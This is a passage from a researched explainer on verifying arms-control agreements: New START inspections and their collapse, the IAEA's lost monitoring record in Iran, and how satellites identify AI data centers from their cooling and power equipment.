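The Soviet Union was also encrypting part of its telemetry. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty. The Soviet Union encrypted more after the signing, and in the mid-1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that this broke the Soviet commitment. Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans were missing. The US government would not say, because the answer would have revealed what its stations could pick up and what its analysts could do with the data.

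The wording of the clause had caused the deadlock. A state that complains that concealment "impedes verification" has to explain how it verifies, which intelligence agencies do not want to do. AI agreements that borrow the phrase will have the same problem. START I (1991) avoided this problem by banning nearly all encryption of test telemetry and requiring each side to hand over its recordings.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

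To defend its whole territory against missiles, a country would need large radars to guide its interceptors, and those radars take years to build. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.

In the summer of 1983 US satellites photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 750 kilometers away, and the radar faced northeast across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory. The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. The two governments took the dispute to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had created to deal with ambiguous situations under the treaty, according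 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit. Members of the US Congress visited the unfinished site in 1987 at Soviet invitation. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar.

The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, write that compliance is verified "when one can reliably detect noncompliance." The violation at Krasnoyarsk could be reliably detected, largely because the rule concerned the radar's location and direction, which photographs show. A rule about the radar's purpose alone would have left the two governments arguing over intentions. Even so, the Soviet admission came six years after the photographs and required a change of leadership. The delay did little military harm, since the radar was never finished and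 a single radar could not have defended the country.

### What New START added

START I brought regular on-site inspections to long-range weapons, but it still assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which took effect on February 5, 2011, limited the warheads actually on the missiles. Each side could have:

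- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not

A launcher counted as deployed if it held a missile. The limit of 800 kept either side from holding a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because in peacetime both countries keep bomber weapons in storage.

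Satellites could still do much of the work on launchers. For warheads, the parties added a set of measures that needed the host state's cooperation:

| Measure | What each side had to do | What the other side learned |
|---|---|---|
| Type One inspections, up to 10 a year | Open bases with deployed missiles or bombers | The load on a missile chosen by the inspectors |
| Type Two inspections, up to 8 a year | Open sites holding only non-deployed, converted or eliminated systems | That declared-empty launchers were empty and converted ones could no longer deliver nuclear weapons |
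| Data exchange, twice a year | Declare totals, and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base | A baseline for judging later changes |
| Notifications | Report new, moved, eliminated or reclassified weapons | What had changed since the last exchange |
| Unique identifiers | Put a code on each missile, launcher and bomber | Whether an item was the one declared for that site |
| Telemetry | Share data on up to five launches a year, by mutual agreement | How the missiles performed in tests |

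The measures supported one another. An identifier is of little use without a list of where each coded item should be, and the list cannot be verified unless someone can read the codes on the missiles.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

A missile's warheads can't be seen from outside, because a nose cone covers them and a silo lid or submarine hatch covers the missile. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry, reports that all 400 deployed US land-based missiles carry one warhead each, but about half of them could carry three. A perfect count of the missiles from orbit would therefore not show whether they held 400 warheads or about 800.

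Under New START, inspectors settled the number for a single missile as follows:

1. They named a base at short notice, and the host had an hour to stop movements there.
2. The host declared how many reentry vehicles stood on each deployed missile at the base. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host's crew either exposed the front section in the launcher or removed it and drove it to another building. The inspectors kept the vehicles in sight so that nobody could add or take away a warhead on the way.
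5. The crew showed the reentry vehicles under a cover that hid their exact shape. The inspectors counted the bumps and compared the number with the declaration.
6. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

The host had to commit to a number for every missile on the base before it knew which one the inspectors would open. A satellite could not have replaced the people at steps 4 and 5, because it passes overhead in minutes, while the inspectors watched the front section from the moment it left the missile.

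Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one side put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, and the other spent all ten visits at missile bases and chose missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in one year and about 79% over three years. If only 1% were overloaded, the chance would be about 10% a year. Small-scale cheating could therefore go undetected for some time, but the cheating government would have to keep making false declarations and risk the inspectors choosing an overloaded missile.

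The procedure had other gaps. Morić and Korda report that Russia often had time to move mobile launchers off a base in the hour before the lockdown. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers the United States used on its Trident submarine missiles, which they feared might hide more than eight warheads.

### How access ended

Cooperation under New START ended in stages, as did Iran's cooperation with nuclear inspectors in the same years. In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty to February 5, 2026, the only extension it allowed.

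When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia announced that it was exempting its sites from them. It argued that Western sanctions on flights and visas prevented Russian inspectors from making equivalent visits to the United States. That autumn Russia also called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the parties discussed problems with the treaty.

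On February 21, 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to PBS, he said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia gave formal notice on February 28 and stopped sending data and notifications the same day, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

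The United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures, withholding its own data starting in March 2023 and its notifications starting on June 1. It also stopped sharing telemetry. These steps gave Russia a reason to return, but they also left each government without the other's declarations. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries announce ballistic missile launches in advance, was still working in late 2025.

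In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the US government gave no formal reply, and New START expired on February 5, 2026. The news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for longer. Later that month a State Department official denied any such understanding, according to *State Department Official: No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia* (2026), from the news site Antiwar.com. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said Moscow would stay within the limits as long as Washington did.

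Informal limits also lack agreed definitions. For example, Lewis and Stein (2026) argue in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on arms control, that without the treaty's definitions, Russia can call its Oreshnik missile intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits.

New START's expiry also ended its promise, in Article X, not to interfere with satellites. Krepon warned in 2010 that such protections could lapse treaty by treaty. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023. Of the agreements on Krepon's list, only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, seems to be still in force between the United States and Russia. It renews every five years unless a party objects. Its clause protects satellites only for checking the test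 limit, and nothing in the treaty would stop either country from hiding missiles.

### What the United States could still judge

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what the United States knew about Russian compliance at the end of 2024, almost five years after the last inspection. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits, but it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout the year. It wrote that Russia had probably been close to that limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

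Russia's narrow margin helps explain this split. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. A Russian missile submarine can carry 16 missiles with several warheads each, so a single boat returning from maintenance can add dozens of warheads to the total. While the treaty was working, Russia had to report such changes. Once the notifications and data declarations stopped, US analysts had to infer the changes and had no current total to apply them to.

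The State Department acknowledged that some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads would have remained even with inspections, but it called the missing information "uniquely valuable." It also did not consider Russia's noncompliance a threat to US national security, since a few extra warheads make little difference to arsenals of this size.

Morić and Korda take the department's confidence as a sign that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after inspections end. The Federation of American Scientists likewise stresses that national technical means detected the possible small excess. Both points have some force, since US intelligence was evidently following Russian forces in detail. But as far as anyone knows, the monitoring never had to detect a large violation in those years. The analysts could also draw on nine years of inspections and on Russian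 data up to 2022, which become less useful as Russia replaces the missiles that inspectors once opened.

The public may now hear less about such judgments. While the treaty was in force, the US government had to report to the Senate every year on its implementation and certify that satellites and other national means were sufficient to monitor Russia. NTI notes that those duties ended with the treaty and wants Congress to restore them.

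The limits now matter most for how quickly either side could add warheads to weapons it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the following:

| Force | Warheads the US could add | Warheads Russia could add | Time the US would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons stored at the bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months, as each boat returns to port |
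| Land-based missiles | Up to about 400 | About 400 | Longer, with several years to refill 50 empty silos |

The fastest way to add warheads is to load them onto bombers, whose actual loads New START never counted. Loading would involve visible activity at air bases, although satellites might miss some transfers from nearby bunkers. Submarines take longer to load but are harder to monitor, because the crew can close the hatches over any number of warheads. Lewis expected US submarines to start leaving port with more warheads and noted that the Russians would not know. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told a Senate committee that Russia might quickly pull ahead if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

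### Talks in late 2026

No negotiations on a replacement for New START were under way at the beginning of December 2026. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On October 20 he again called for dialogue on strategic stability. The same day Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, told reporters that Russia saw no grounds for resuming arms control talks with the United States, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Moscow may want talks in principle while considering relations too poor to hold them.

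Washington wants China included. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps toward limits. The Reuters account in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), adds that they gave no timetable and that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump told Fox News that China, asked to stop building weapons, responded by asking whether the United States would cut 2,000. Xi's statement for the meeting left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control, but it is too early to tell whether the omission was deliberate.

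Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed an interim step in its December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The five recognized nuclear powers would freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of a freeze on launchers, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile's closed nose cone.

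### Displays for satellites in place of inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors*, a study that Morić and Korda published through the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University in November 2025, is an attempt to verify what missiles carry under their nose cones without admitting anyone to a base. Under its plan, Russia and the United States would first reaffirm the New START limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and renew their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each side would then display selected weapons to the other's satellites on request.

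The study tests parts of this idea on existing images from optical and radar satellites. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through clouds. Analysts can also compare the echoes from two passes over the same ground to find where vehicles have disturbed the surface.

| What to check | What the host would do | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
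| Number of silos | Refrain from hiding them | Independent analysts found hundreds of new Chinese silos in two months of 2021 |
| Whether a silo or submarine tube holds a missile | Open the lid in a time window that the other side chooses | Commercial images show the inside, but not clearly enough to tell a missile canister from a water seal |
| Warheads on a missile | Take off the nose cone as a satellite passes | Only photographs taken on the ground |
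| Bombers | Paint a code on the wings or fuselage | A program picked out and classified aircraft in radar images of a Russian air base |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and show them while they are at base | Commercial images distinguished launcher types in Pakistan by size and number of axles |
| Stored warheads | Lay sand, chains or reflectors on access roads | Radar revealed vehicle tracks at an electricity substation in Canada |

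The evidence is good for silos, bombers and large vehicles but weakest for warheads, which were the main reason for having inspectors. A reentry vehicle is roughly half a meter wide at its base. In the sharpest ordinary commercial images, where one pixel covers about 30 centimeters, it would be less than two pixels across. At 10 centimeters per pixel it would be about five, which might be enough to count several standing side by side. Government satellites can reach that resolution, as Trump revealed in 2019 by tweeting a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch.

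Morić and Korda favor commercial images partly because a government could publish them as proof of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. To count warheads, though, a government would currently have to rely on secret images and ask others to trust its reading of them. That may change, since the US company Albedo has held a license since 2021 to sell images with a resolution of about 10 centimeters.

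The parties could avoid the problem with a counting rule like SALT II's, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Such a rule needs no inspectors, but the count is wrong whenever actual loads differ from the assigned ones. If the rule assigned one warhead to every US land-based missile, the United States could add about 400 warheads without breaking it. If it assigned three to every missile capable of carrying them, about 200 missiles with one warhead each would count as 600 warheads, and a country that had reduced its loads would get no credit.

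Morić and Korda also acknowledge that a satellite cannot tell a warhead from a decoy, though a host would have little reason to display a decoy and have it counted. A state could put a dummy missile in a silo or time its work for hours when no satellite is overhead. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so the watching side needs images more often than that. To stop a host from changing a missile's load before a display, the notice would have to be shorter than the time its crew needs to make the change. In one passage they suggest that the system could give the same transparency as New START, but in another they expect a lower chance of detecting violations at first. The lower estimate is easier to defend until someone has tested a warhead display from orbit.

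Displays to satellites would be easier to arrange than visits. They would require no visas or flights, the obstacles Russia cited in August 2022, and one side could request many more displays a year than the 18 inspections New START allowed. But Putin's objection in 2023 went beyond travel. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, which the proposal needs from the start, even though neither required Americans to visit its bases. Under the proposal, Russia would also have to open its silos to the satellites of a country that Putin accuses of seeking Russia's defeat.

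## Iran: when the inspectors' cameras went dark

New START inspectors could check a base and leave, because a missile force changes slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has to track material that is much easier to move. Iran's most highly enriched uranium would fit in a few dozen cylinders the size of scuba tanks. Satellites cannot see them through a roof, and a few vans could carry them away overnight. The agency therefore needs a continuous record of the material, and it can keep one only with Iran's help. Since 2021 Iran has withdrawn that help in stages.

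Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outward. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so inspectors need to know how much uranium Iran has, how far it has enriched it and how many centrifuges it has.

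### How inspectors keep a continuous record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Iran's took effect in 1974. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a quarterly report dated February 27, lists 22 facilities that Iran has declared under it. For a cylinder of enriched uranium at one of them, the record builds up like this:

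1. The operator reports the cylinder's weight, enrichment and location. Iran also gives the agency the plant's design, so that inspectors know where uranium can enter and leave.
2. Inspectors weigh the cylinder, measure the gamma rays from its uranium-235 and may send a sample to a laboratory.
3. They put a numbered seal on the valve or the storeroom door. Nobody can open it without leaving a trace.
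4. A camera in a tamper-evident housing photographs the room at set intervals.
5. In the enrichment hall, a monitor on the pipes measures gamma rays and the pressure and temperature of the gas, and calculates the enrichment around the clock.
6. On the next visit, inspectors check the seals, go through the pictures and compare them with what the operator has reported.

If the seal is intact and the pictures show nobody near the cylinder, the old measurement still holds. If the camera was off or someone broke the seal, inspectors have to measure again, and they cannot be sure what happened in between. The agency calls the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

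The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". For highly enriched uranium (20% and above), one significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of that much within a month. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains that amount (25 / 0.6).

These methods cover only what a state has declared. To look for undeclared work, the agency relies on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it voluntarily during two periods. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, reported that the protocol was working in September 2020, when inspectors took environmental samples at one of two suspect locations and had a date to visit the other.

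### What the 2015 deal added

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its enriched stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, in return for sanctions relief. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect in January 2016. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) describes its monitoring as the most intrusive anywhere, with seals, cameras, sensors, daily inspections and a procedure for investigating suspected secret facilities.

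The deal also covered things that ordinary safeguards leave out. A safeguards agreement applies to uranium, so it does not cover a centrifuge that has never held any. Under the JCPOA, inspectors also monitored the workshops that made rotor tubes (the spinning cylinders) and bellows (flexible joints in some rotors), and they tracked uranium ore concentrate from the mines. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to divert both centrifuges and uranium past inspectors who were counting them. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this work, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

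The United States left the deal in May 2018. According to CNN, Iran kept to the access rules and the limits until mid-2019, when it began to exceed the cap on its stock of enriched uranium. The cameras stayed for another year and a half.

### February 2021: Iran keeps the recordings

In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring unless other governments eased sanctions. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's monitoring measures. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to declare a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version requires this only 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

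Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had flown to Tehran two days earlier and negotiated a stopgap. The cameras in the centrifuge workshops would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if sanctions ended. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement, so they had a good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran had, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making. They could recover that information later as long as the recordings existed.

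### Karaj, June 2021

On June 23, 2021, sabotage that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran. The attack destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran took all four down. When Iran showed inspectors the remains in September, the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing.

Iran said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras, and it refused until December to let the agency install new ones. In January 2022 it told the agency it was moving production to a workshop in Isfahan, where inspectors had to set up cameras again. Satellite images had shown damage to the Karaj building, but they could not show how many rotors left it in the six months without a working camera. The older recordings would not have covered those months either, even if Iran had handed them over.

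### June 2022: Iran removes 27 cameras

On June 8, 2022, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Over the next few days Iran took down 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at its Natanz plant. About 40 cameras required by the safeguards agreement stayed in place. Grossi warned that after three or four weeks the agency would not be able to reconstruct what it had missed.

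With the cameras gone, there were no recordings to hand over later. That September the agency told its board that any new baseline for centrifuges would take a long time to establish and would remain uncertain. Iran let the agency put some cameras back in Isfahan workshops in 2023 but again kept the recordings. By 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

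Visits to the enrichment plants still produced important findings. In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring the change. Their samples contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations. Satellites could not have detected the changed connections or the particles. Later that year Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

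By then inspectors would have had little time to detect a move toward a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington group that analyzes the agency's reports, estimated in November 2024 that Iran could turn part of its stock of 60% enriched uranium into 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less, using only four linked groups (cascades) of advanced centrifuges. It added that the agency might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed the inspectors. Monthly checks would have been too slow, so the end of daily access in 2021 mattered more as the stock grew.

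### June 2025: the uranium record stops

On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated in the investigation of undeclared material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Under modified Code 3.1, the agency would have learned of the plant when Iran decided to build it. Inspectors arranged to visit the next day but canceled when Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting stopped on June 24. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

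The IAEA estimated Iran's stock on the day the attacks began from Iran's last declarations, its own earlier checks and the plants' past operating records:

| Enrichment | Uranium, as hexafluoride |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Iran held another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other chemical forms. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or 10.6 significant quantities. The record was good until it stopped, since inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, about 98%.

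On June 13 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, which could have included moving the uranium. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the suspension to concerns about the safety of the sites and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. At the end of July the agency reminded Iran that the monthly check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

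Outsiders could see much of the damage. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Nobody outside Iran has published a count of the uranium since the strikes, and governments had to rely on inference and intelligence. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western powers believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% is intact, and diplomats have said that much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

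### September 2025: a partial return after Cairo

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. On September 9, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections at every declared facility, including the bombed ones. In a statement the next day, Grossi called the suspension of inspections after the attacks "inevitable" (IAEA, 2025).

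Over the following months Iran let inspectors into 12 of the 13 facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. The other, a power plant in early construction, had no nuclear material. Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed facilities or report on the uranium there. From the visits, inspectors established that nobody was separating plutonium at two Tehran facilities as of late December 2025, but they could not answer the question about the 60% uranium.

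The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. In late September, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted came back into force. On November 11, according to an AP story carried by CFJC Today, Iran wrote that any cooperation would depend on its Supreme National Security Council. On November 20, the board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

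Satellites still provided evidence, though most of it was hard to interpret. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium there. It had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow, but wrote that it could not confirm the purpose without going inside. Trucks at a tunnel entrance could be bringing concrete to protect the uranium from another strike, or they could be taking it away.

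### February to November 2026: war, a vote and no talks

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time in nine months. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June 4, describes what the agency could see from outside. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Inspectors entered only one facility, Bushehr, in the first days of June.

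In February the agency said it could not verify the size of the uranium stock at the bombed facilities, but in June it said the same of Iran's whole stock. It also could no longer say whether anyone was separating plutonium in Tehran.

On September 9 the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three countries voted in favor, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which proposed the resolution, argued that the agency's statute had required such a report since the finding of June 2025. In their joint speech introducing the resolution, they said the board had repeatedly delayed the report to give Iran time (UK government 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*).

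The vote is unlikely to lead to any penalty. In 2006 the Security Council responded to a similar report by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear work, and it later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, joined Iran in condemning the resolution (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return step by step. It also repeated that it could not rule out the diversion of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.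 The record then stood as follows:

| Item | Last good record | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | Number unknown; Iran holds recordings for some periods and none exist for others |
| Undeclared locations | February 2021 | No visits under the Additional Protocol |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | June 2025 | Amount and location unknown |
| Fourth enrichment plant, Isfahan | None | Exact location unknown |
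| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Inspected |

Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so an inspection there provides almost no information about the other rows.

### Inspection under threat of attack

On the day of the September vote, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, set out the legal case for refusing access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), he said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the agency had been the first to stop, by withdrawing its inspectors for safety reasons, and that the war had caused the loss of continuity of knowledge.

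The facts partly support him. The attacks did stop the inspections, and Iran was still at war. In the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

The agency replies that the safeguards agreement stays in force in all circumstances. In February 2026 Grossi wrote to Iran that its duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of threats, and offered to discuss how inspectors could enter the damaged sites. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments cited the agency's view that no "technical or nuclear safety reason" currently kept inspectors out. That view addresses dangers such as radiation or collapsing tunnels, but not the danger of bombing. The United States, one of the four governments, had carried out some of the bombing.

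Iran's argument is much weaker for the periods and duties that did not involve danger. There was no open war in the eight months between June 2025 and February 2026, and inspectors worked at a dozen other Iranian facilities. The written report on the uranium does not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Japan made this distinction in November 2025. *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025) acknowledged the difficulties at the bombed sites but urged Iran to submit the report without delay. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If an agreement could restore access, Iran was withholding it at least partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

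Iran does have a reason to withhold the report, other than being unable to produce it. If a report giving the uranium's location leaked, it could serve as a list of targets. In its November letter, Iran complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The reward also suggests that satellites and intelligence had not answered all of Washington's questions.

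The board found Iran in noncompliance on June 12, 2025, the day before the first strike, over uranium traces that the agency had been investigating for years. These dates contradict the Iranian foreign ministry's further claim that the "noncompliance" is a result of the attacks. The attacks do explain most of what the agency lost afterward, but Iran had already ended the centrifuge record in stages between 2021 and 2022.

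### Rebuilding a baseline

If Iran readmitted the inspectors, they could establish what is there now, but not everything that happened while they were away. How much the missing history matters depends on what they are counting.

For uranium, inspectors use a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The opening figure for the 60% material is 440.9 kg. If inspectors found every cylinder with its old weight and enrichment, they would have strong evidence that Iran had not used the material. If they found only 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would be almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran could say that the bombing had scattered it, and that might be true, since escaped uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air and settles as particles that nobody can collect and weigh. Samples from the rubble could show that some uranium had escaped,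 but they could hardly show whether the amount was 10 kg or 40 kg.

Centrifuges are harder to account for because the starting count is out of date. Inspectors could count the surviving machines, examine the wreckage of the others and compare the total with Iran's production records and purchases of materials such as carbon fiber. But Iran would have written the production records, and a state hiding rotors would leave those rotors out.

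Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges installed before the strikes, so a reconstruction accurate to 5% could miss 1,000 machines. The plant in the 2024 estimate would need only about 700, in four cascades of roughly 170 each.

The agency has asked Iran to start by submitting a special report on all its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors would enter each site. Inspectors would measure what they find, attach new seals and install cameras, and the new record would start from that day. For earlier years, they would depend on Iran's documents, any recordings it had kept, environmental samples and intelligence from other governments. These sources can contradict a false account, as the particles at Fordow showed.

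## Finding data centers from outside

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors. This heat is the closest thing AI has to the shock from an underground nuclear test, because running the chips always produces it and monitors can look for it without the operator's permission. The shock reaches seismometers abroad on its own, whereas a monitor looking for heat has to photograph the right building. But the monitor has more time, because a data center stays in the same place for years and a test is over in a second.

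### What satellites show

Epoch AI, a research organization that gathers data on AI, keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its analysts look for three features that together set such a site apart from a warehouse or a factory:

- cooling equipment, which looks like rows of boxes or towers with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building
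- a substation, which in the United States is an open gray lot full of electrical equipment and in China is often a building with cables coming out

An analyst can pick out most of this in images where one pixel covers 50 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels under 30 centimeters.

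The analysts usually begin with news reports, company statements, permits or databases. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centers without such a lead, because the buildings may look too ordinary.

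Satellites are best at following construction. A large site usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and an analyst can date its stages, from cleared land and foundations to steel, roof and cooling. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the operator plans. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel was still unfinished in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a rival government would have known from the images not to rely on the announcement.

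### One campus in numbers

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity mainly from satellite images, using a model of cooling equipment that Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of products. The size of a cooling unit and of its fans gives the heat the unit can remove. Two formulas then give power:

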